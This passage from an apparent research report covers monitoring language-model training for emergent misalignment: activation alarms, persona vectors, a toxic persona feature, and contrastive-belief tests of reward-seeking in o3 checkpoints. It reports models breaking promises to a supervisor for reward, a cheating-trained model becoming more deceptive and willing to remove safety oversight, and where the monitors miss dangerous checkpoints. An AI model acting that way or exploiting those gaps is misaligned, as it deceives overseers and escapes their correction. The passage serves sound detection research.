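An alarm that responds to any large change would be little use, because ordinary fine-tuning changes activations too. Nghiem and colleagues tested for this problem with a fourth dataset, in which the answers endorse reckless behaviour in extreme sports. GPT-4o wrote a safety-conscious answer to each prompt, and the researchers trained separate copies of each model on the two sets of answers.

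The careful answers also caused drift, 72% as large as the drift from the reckless answers in Llama and 65% as large in Qwen. The alarm's predicted rates differed more. The rate it predicted for the careful version was 21% of the rate for the reckless version in Llama and 39% in Qwen. Measured misalignment was at most 0.5% after careful answers and between 7.4% and 26.4% after reckless ones.

The alarm missed 6 of the experiment's 96 dangerous checkpoints and flagged 2 of its 216 safe ones. The six it missed had measured rates between 6.1% and 8.3%, where the labels are least reliable. Qwen had only eight dangerous checkpoints, and the alarm missed four of them.

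Drift from harmless data also builds up over longer runs. In runs of 626 steps on Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, an alarm based only on the main axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. The researchers removed most of these false alarms by adding the step number and the drift per step as inputs, and by including a long harmless run in the calibration. The revised alarm caught every dangerous checkpoint in equally long runs on financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the Alpaca checkpoints in any model. Alarms that used all seven traits with the step number worked less well, and one flagged 95% of Llama's Alpaca checkpoints.

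### When the alarm needs recalibration

Drift along the main axis built up over about 60 steps with LoRA, but with full fine-tuning it had levelled off by the first reading, at step 10. The amount of drift therefore no longer showed how far the model had gone towards misalignment. The alarm still ranked checkpoints well, with an AUC of 0.93, but its predicted rates were too low. At the old threshold, it missed 21.7% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged none of the safe ones. Monitoring full fine-tuning this way requires several readings within the first 10 steps.

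Other changes caused larger failures:

| Change | Missed by the original alarm | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 21.7% | 8.9%, with a lower threshold |
| Qwen2.5 14B, using an alarm from the smaller models | 100% | 16.4%, after refitting |
| Phi-4 14B, using an alarm from the smaller models | 0% | 0%, after refitting |
| Starting from a misaligned model | 100% | No setting worked well |

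The 8.9% is optimistic because the researchers chose the lower threshold using the labels of the test checkpoints. The alarm probably fails on models that start out misaligned because it measures change since step 0, and such a model may not need to change much to stay misaligned. After refitting, the best compromise required raising both the alarm threshold and the cutoff for "dangerous" to about 22%. Even then, the alarm missed 21% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 10% of safe ones.

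Small changes to the method can also matter. When GPT-4.1 paraphrased the system prompts that define the traits, the AUC hardly changed, but the share of checkpoints missed at the same threshold rose from 1.8% to 8.8%. Frozen probes can fail in the same way.

Calibration also needs examples of misaligned checkpoints. In one experiment, the researchers removed all the harmful-advice datasets from an enlarged calibration set and tested the alarm on them. It missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. When they also removed the extreme-sports data, it missed 68% overall and every dangerous checkpoint in three of the four models. For Qwen and Gemma, the remaining calibration data contained no checkpoint above 6%. A random forest only averages rates from its calibration data, so it could not have predicted a rate above the threshold, however far the activations drifted. Before relying on an alarm for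 a model, a developer should check that the model's calibration runs include enough clearly misaligned checkpoints.

### Persona vectors

Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 to monitor and control character traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method needs only a plain-language description of the trait. An automated procedure produces examples that show the trait and examples that don't, and the persona vector is the difference between the model's average activations on the two sets.

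The trait directions in the seven-trait alarm are similar to persona vectors, but Nghiem and colleagues computed them from activations at the last token of the prompt. For the comparison in the first table, they built an "evil" persona vector with Chen and colleagues' procedure, which uses activations from the model's answers. They had each model write 1,000 pairs of evil and helpful answers and kept the pairs that were coherent and clearly showed the difference.

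The vector's AUC was 0.939, compared with 0.989 for the seven traits, so it was still a mostly reliable signal of misalignment. Its high rate of false flags was partly due to the linear regression. Replacing that with a random forest reduced false flags from 25.5% to 8.4%, but increased missed checkpoints from 3.7% to 14.7%. A persona vector is a reasonable choice when a developer is worried about one specific trait and can tolerate extra tests.

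### Monitoring the weight updates

A monitor can also read the weights themselves, which requires no prompts at all. For a LoRA run, the simplest reading is the size of the added matrices,

‖BA‖ = √(sum of the squared entries of BA)

multiplied by LoRA's fixed scaling factor. Nghiem and colleagues tested this too. A single total for the whole model missed 50.2% of dangerous checkpoints and flagged 16.7% of safe ones. Keeping a separate size for each layer reduced these figures to 17.1% and 10.8%, so where the weights change carries useful information.

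The size of a weight update doesn't show whether the training was harmful, because harmless training can move the weights just as far. Fierro and Roger (2026) work with the direction of weight changes, steering models by adding and subtracting weights. To adapt this for monitoring, a developer could fine-tune one copy of a model to behave badly and another to behave well, take the difference between their weights, and measure how closely each checkpoint's update aligns with that difference. As with a trait direction, the developer would need to calibrate this reading against measured behaviour and run a control with harmless data.

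### The toxic persona feature

Directions chosen in advance can detect only the traits someone thought to include. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) instead searched all 2.1 million features of a sparse autoencoder for those that changed during fine-tuning. They trained the autoencoder on the middle layer of GPT-4o, using pretraining text, and kept it fixed while they fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice or insecure code. They then compared each feature's average strength on 44 test prompts before and after fine-tuning.

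The researchers took the 1,000 features that had grown most and steered the original model with each of them. Ten features controlled misalignment especially strongly. The most effective one, which they called the toxic persona feature, fires on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned versions reduced such answers.

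The change in this feature also separated every misaligned model from every aligned one in the researchers' main comparison. However, they had selected the feature partly because it grew in many of those same misaligned models, which weakens the result.

The evidence for early warning comes from experiments that mixed good and bad training data. With 6,000 examples, misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. When 5% was bad, the feature had already risen substantially, while the models' misalignment score was still 0%. In another experiment, the researchers described a score of 0.1% as a single answer, which suggests that they graded about 1,000 answers per model. If they graded as many here, a score of 0% makes a true rate above about 0.3% unlikely.

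Each point in this comparison is a finished model trained on a different mixture, so the feature rose at a smaller share of bad data, but not necessarily at an earlier training step. Tracking the feature through individual training runs would test the timing. One suitable run is the retraining of a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1% within 35 steps. If the feature weakened before the score fell, that would support using the feature as a leading indicator.

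The feature also rose in a version of GPT-4o trained on examples of cheating on coding tests. That model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but on other tests it was more deceptive and more willing to remove safety oversight than a version trained on honest solutions. So when a feature like this rises but a behavioural test shows no misalignment, developers should try a wider range of tests before dismissing the rise as a false alarm.

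The search needed a known problem and prompts that reveal it. To check how much the search depended on those prompts, Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much they grew on the fine-tuning data alone. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still in the top 100. A person reading descriptions of those 100 could have noticed them, but confirming that they cause misalignment would still require measuring a behaviour. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) suggests developing such methods into a general early-warning system for training.

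### Reward-seeking across a reinforcement learning run

The alarms described so far were all tested on supervised fine-tuning, where developers know what the training data contains. In reinforcement learning, a program or model called the grader scores the answers, and the model being trained can earn high scores for the wrong reason. One such reason is reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, a reward-seeking model gives the same answers as a well-behaved one.

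Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believes. They took several checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. The documents for one copy said that the grader rewards completing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the documents for the other copy said the reverse.

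In the test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool and then finds that it can't complete the task without it. These are the rates at which the copies broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Told that the grader rewards completion | Told that the grader rewards honesty | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended far more on what it believed the grader wanted. The researchers found a similar trend with harmless code preferences, such as single or double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding tests, the models increasingly followed the grader over users or leadership as training went on, though the trend was stronger in some tests than others. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, such as users and leadership, the gap changed comparatively little or not at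 all.

To check the method, the researchers trained three copies of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, one to please the grader, one to please the user and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the measured gap favoured the authority each copy was trained to please. In a version of the same model trained to cheat for reward, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

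Unlike an internal reading, this trajectory measures the behaviour of altered copies of the model. Each point requires fine-tuning two copies on about 20 million tokens each, which is too slow for a routine alarm. The fine-tuning itself also changes behaviour. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents made the model break promises much less often than before, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The difference between the two copies' rates is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

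A late checkpoint could also have a larger gap because it learned the documents better. The flat gaps between other authorities don't rule this out, since a model that favours neither would have a gap near zero however well it learned the documents. Comparing how well each checkpoint recalls the documents would help, particularly because Højmark and colleagues report low recall in some of their test environments.

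Reading the model's written reasoning would have taken less effort but been less informative. On tests designed to reveal reward-seeking, two checkpoints from the o3 training mentioned the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts, so counting such remarks would barely have distinguished them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, recommends auditing checkpoints for reward-seeking during training.

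### Internal readings in system cards

Developers have begun to report internal measurements from the training of their own large models. Højmark and colleagues describe an example from Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, the safety report released with the model. A monitor that reads activations found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled reinforcement learning episodes, including some where neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. This single percentage doesn't show whether the awareness grew during training.

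The measurement for Claude Fable 5 comes closer to tracking change over time. Linear probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easily they could be exploited for reward, and this difference grew over training. The model's unwritten reasoning about graders also grew. Steering against the grader representation changed the model's behaviour and lowered its reward, which is evidence that the model used this information to earn reward.

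To use such a reading as an alarm, a developer would have to calibrate it in the same way as the seven traits, with examples of runs that went wrong and runs that didn't. They would also have to keep the reading out of the training objective, because a frozen probe becomes unreliable once training targets its score.

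## What the analysis costs in compute

Developers can measure a model's internals at every checkpoint only if each measurement takes little compute. Some measurements take less than a second per checkpoint, while others take far longer than the fine-tuning run. The estimates here use the same example as the storage figures, Llama 3.1 8B with 13 checkpoints.

### Assumptions

A forward pass, which turns text into predictions, takes about two arithmetic operations per weight per token, and a backward pass, which computes gradients, takes about four. For a model with 8.03 billion weights, a forward pass therefore takes about 16 billion operations per token. An Nvidia H100 GPU running at 40% of its rated speed performs about 400 trillion operations per second, enough for forward passes on about 25,000 tokens.

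| Measurement | Assumed work per checkpoint | One checkpoint | 13 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction reading | 115 prompts of 50 tokens | 0.2 s | 3 s |
| Behavioural test, before grading | 72 answers of 300 tokens | 1.4 s | 19 s |
| Circuit for one task | 1,000 input pairs of 30 tokens | 20 s | 4.4 min |
| Crosscoder | 100 million tokens | 1.2 h | 16 h |
| Local learning coefficient | 4,000 sampling steps on 102,400 tokens each | 14 h | 177 h |

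For comparison, full fine-tuning for 1,000 steps of 8,000 tokens would take about 16 minutes. All these figures leave out loading time, idle hardware and failed attempts, so actual totals will be higher.

### Readings and behavioural tests

Nghiem and colleagues used 115 prompts for their seven-trait alarm. Projecting the activations onto seven directions adds almost no compute to the forward passes. Loading a 16 GB checkpoint from a disk that reads 2 GB per second takes 8 seconds, much longer than taking the measurements, so it makes sense to load each checkpoint once and run all the measurements that need little compute together.

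Writing answers is slower because the model produces them one token at a time. For each token, the GPU has to read all 16 GB of weights from memory, which takes about 5 milliseconds on an H100. If the GPU generates all 72 answers together, at 300 tokens each, this takes at least 1.4 seconds. A second model then has to grade each answer, which takes 936 calls for 13 checkpoints.

With so few checkpoints, reading directions instead of running behavioural tests saves a trivial amount of GPU time. The saving becomes substantial for measurements after every step. Over 1,000 steps, direction readings take about 4 minutes, while behavioural tests take at least 24 minutes and need 72,000 grading calls.

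Calibrating an alarm can use as much compute as the alarm saves. Nghiem and colleagues used 12 calibration runs per model, with 13 checkpoints each. Grading the checkpoints' answers took 11,232 calls per model, as many as it would take to test every checkpoint of 12 later runs. A developer who plans only a few runs would do better to test behaviour directly.

### Circuits

EAP-IG, the gradient-based method for scoring a circuit's edges, needs one clean pass and one corrupted pass per example, then a forward and a backward pass at each point between the two inputs. Wang and colleagues used five points. Counting a backward pass as two forward passes, the total is

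1 + 1 + 5 × (1 + 2) = 17 forward passes

With 1,000 pairs of 30 tokens, the calculation takes about 20 seconds per checkpoint. It has to be repeated for each task, so six tasks at 13 checkpoints would take about 27 minutes.

Finding the smallest faithful circuit takes extra compute. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* describes a binary search over circuit sizes, from one edge to 5% of all edges. Llama 3.1 8B has about 540,000 edges between its attention heads, MLP blocks, input and output, so the search would need up to 15 trials. Each trial runs the examples through the model again, so the search roughly doubles the compute needed for the analysis.

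Testing every edge directly would take far more compute because, as *Beyond Patching* explains, it requires one forward pass per edge. For the same 1,000 examples, it would take about 180 GPU-hours per checkpoint for a single task. A practical compromise is to score all the edges with gradients and test only the most important ones directly.

### Dictionaries

Dictionaries need far more text than readings or circuits do, and they have many weights of their own. At width 4,096, a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features has 4,096 × 32,768 weights in its encoder and the same number in its decoder, or 0.27 billion in total. A crosscoder with a separate encoder and decoder for each of 13 checkpoints has 3.5 billion, almost half as many as the language model.

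Training in 32-bit precision with Adam takes about 16 bytes per weight to store the weight, its gradient and two running averages. The autoencoder therefore needs 4.3 GB of GPU memory and the crosscoder 56 GB, not counting the language model or the activations.

Storing the activations can take even more space. For one layer, 100 million tokens at 2 bytes per number take

100,000,000 × 4,096 × 2 bytes ≈ 0.8 TB

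per checkpoint, or 10.6 TB for all 13. That is about 50 times the space the checkpoints themselves take up.

The alternative is to compute activations as needed. The program runs some text through the checkpoints and holds the activations in memory, which takes 8 GB per checkpoint for one million tokens. It shuffles them, because neighbouring tokens in a text have similar activations, then trains the dictionary on them and discards them.

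A crosscoder needs activations for the same token from every checkpoint. Keeping all 13 models in GPU memory would take 209 GB, but a researcher with less memory can load one checkpoint at a time and add its activations to the buffer. LoRA makes this much easier because the program can keep one copy of the original weights for all 13 checkpoints and swap only the small adapters.

Every new dictionary requires computing the activations again, but training two crosscoders with different sparsity penalties on the same buffer avoids computing them a second time.

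The amount of text each design needs explains most of the difference in cost:

| Design for 13 checkpoints | Tokens run through the models | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed dictionary from the base model | 113 million | 1.4 |
| Pooled dictionary | 113 million | 1.4 |
| One dictionary carried along the run | 160 million | 2.0 |
| Separate dictionaries | 1.3 billion | 16 |
| Crosscoder on all 13 checkpoints | 1.3 billion | 16 |
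| Crosscoder on three checkpoints | 300 million | 3.7 |

The fixed and pooled figures include running one million tokens through each checkpoint after training. The pooled dictionary takes little compute because its 100 million training tokens can be divided among the checkpoints, whereas a crosscoder compares the checkpoints token by token, so every checkpoint must process every token.

Measuring only one position per prompt saves even more storage. Du and colleagues trained their pooled dictionary on activations from the last token of each prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, such activations from 10,000 prompts at 13 checkpoints would take up only about 1 GB. However, the dictionary would not capture how activations change while the model writes its answer.

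### Reported costs

Published GPU times are much higher than these estimates. Minder and colleagues needed about 8 H100-hours per model to collect activations from Gemma 2 2B, and about 10 hours on an older A100 GPU to train each crosscoder. Llama 3.1 8B took 2.5 to 3 times as long, which implies at least 20 H100-hours per model for activations alone. Checking the results added 6 H100-hours per crosscoder for latent scaling, their test for features that only look new, and another 6 for collecting the texts that activate each feature most.

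Bayazit and colleagues trained crosscoders on about 400 million tokens with one A100. Training took about 6 hours with two checkpoints and about 12 hours with three. Adding the third checkpoint therefore roughly doubled the training time, although it made the crosscoder only 50% larger.

He et al. trained a crosscoder for 32 checkpoints in 16 to 32 GPU-hours, with the same width and number of features as in this example. They fitted it to the model's output weights, so they had no activations to compute. Their crosscoder processed about 15 million rows per checkpoint, counting repeats. Scaling that to 100 million tokens and 13 checkpoints gives 43 to 86 GPU-hours, compared with 1.5 hours to train the crosscoder in the estimate above. They trained in 32-bit precision, which is slower and probably explains much of the difference.

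### Sampling the local learning coefficient

The local learning coefficient needs no dictionary, but estimating it involves sampling thousands of small random changes to the weights. According to *The Local Learning Coefficient* (2023), each sample takes about as much compute as one ordinary training step.

*Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) reports running 20 sampling chains of 200 steps at each checkpoint of the two-layer language model with 3 million weights described earlier. This took about 200 hours on an A100 for all checkpoints. Using fewer chains cut the time to about 2 hours per repeat run on a TPU, Google's AI chip. *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers* (2025) reports using eight chains of 4,000 steps for other small models, which took about one TPU-hour per training run.

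The 14 hours per checkpoint in the first table is for the 20 chains of 200 steps on Llama 3.1 8B, with 100 texts of 1,024 tokens per step. Analyzing one checkpoint takes about 50 times as much compute as the fine-tuning run. Finding suitable settings for the sampler requires additional trial runs.

Measuring parts of the model separately multiplies the work. Ji and colleagues covered 144 components of Pythia 1B at 154 checkpoints, which makes 22,176 combinations. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) used 16 to 40 H200 GPUs at once to calculate susceptibilities in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion weights, but didn't record the total hours.

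Compressing a checkpoint might give an indication of the coefficient with less compute. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of Pythia models to fewer and fewer distinct values until the loss rose by 0.5. Over a large range of pretraining checkpoints, the number of distinct values at that point rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² = 0.98). The test needs only forward passes, but a loss increase of 0.5 may be too coarse to detect the small changes made by fine-tuning.

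### A staged plan

Because the methods differ in how much compute they need, a reasonable plan is to run those that need little at all 13 checkpoints, and the more demanding ones only where the first measurements change. The first stage could include trait directions, frozen and refitted probes, the log-probabilities of fixed answers, and a fixed dictionary. If someone has already published a dictionary for the base model, this stage takes about 10 minutes of GPU time under the assumptions above.

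The second stage is to find intervals in which a reading changes by more than its noise and by more than in a harmless control run. If the training program saved the optimizer state, the researcher can rerun those intervals to get more closely spaced checkpoints. The third stage is to train a crosscoder on three checkpoints, from before, during and after the change, and extract circuits at the same points. By the estimates above, the crosscoder takes 3.7 GPU-hours instead of 16. The researcher then steers or disables the resulting features and edges to test whether they matter.

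In Du and colleagues' reinforcement learning run, this plan would put most of the analysis into the burst of formatting changes in the first 50 steps and could miss the later changes in features for reasoning content.

The plan also misses changes that the low-compute readings can't detect, such as a rewired circuit or a new feature outside the fixed dictionary. It could miss a hidden trigger, a case that Nghiem and colleagues left to future work. The first stage would also miss a brief change that starts and ends between two checkpoints.

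One safeguard is to also apply the compute-intensive methods to a randomly chosen interval where the lighter measurements show little change. Adding two checkpoints to the crosscoder raises its compute from 3.7 to about 6 GPU-hours. If that interval contains as much change as the flagged one, the lighter measurements are a poor guide for that run.

### When two checkpoints are enough

The strongest argument against tracking is how much a simple comparison of two models can reveal. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran 10,000 ordinary web texts through a model before and after fine-tuning. At each of the first five token positions j, they averaged the difference at the middle layer:

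δⱼ = average of (h_fine-tuned,ⱼ − h_original,ⱼ)

On an 8-billion-parameter model, the two sets of forward passes would take about 4 seconds. The researchers then translated each difference into tokens and used it to steer the fine-tuned model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the tokens included "stocks" and "investments", although the web texts were unrelated to finance. For a model that had picked up a preference for cats from training on number sequences, they included "cat" and "kitty".

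To measure how informative this was, they gave the results to an AI agent and asked it to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning. They tested 33 models with 1 to 32 billion weights, fine-tuned to learn false facts, harmful advice, a secret word or a preference for cats. With five questions to the models, the agent identified the broad purpose in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The first agent was less successful with details, earning one of the top two grades for only 30% of the models.

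These models may be unusually easy to interpret. Each had trained on data with a single theme, and the researchers suspect that the models overfitted by representing that theme all the time. When the researchers replaced that part of the activation with the original model's, the models predicted the fine-tuning data less well, but two of the three tested predicted ordinary text better.

More varied training data removed most of the effect. Adding one ordinary text for every ten fine-tuning texts weakened the traces considerably. When the two were mixed in equal amounts, the agents' average grade no longer exceeded the minimum for identifying the broad topic, though some models also learned the false facts less well. Ordinary chat training left little or no detectable trace. The method is therefore a good first check on a narrowly fine-tuned model, but if it finds nothing in a broadly trained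 model, that is weak evidence that the model is unchanged.

Repeating the calculation at all 13 checkpoints would take under a minute, so it belongs in the first stage of the plan whenever intermediate checkpoints exist.

With LoRA, checkpoints take little storage and the simplest readings take little compute, so it makes sense to collect both as a precaution. The analyses that need more compute are worth running when the timing of a change affects a decision. For example, if the final model has a harmful trait, a developer who wants to release the latest checkpoint without it needs to know when the trait appeared, but one who plans to remove the bad data and retrain from the beginning can usually analyze just the starting and final models.
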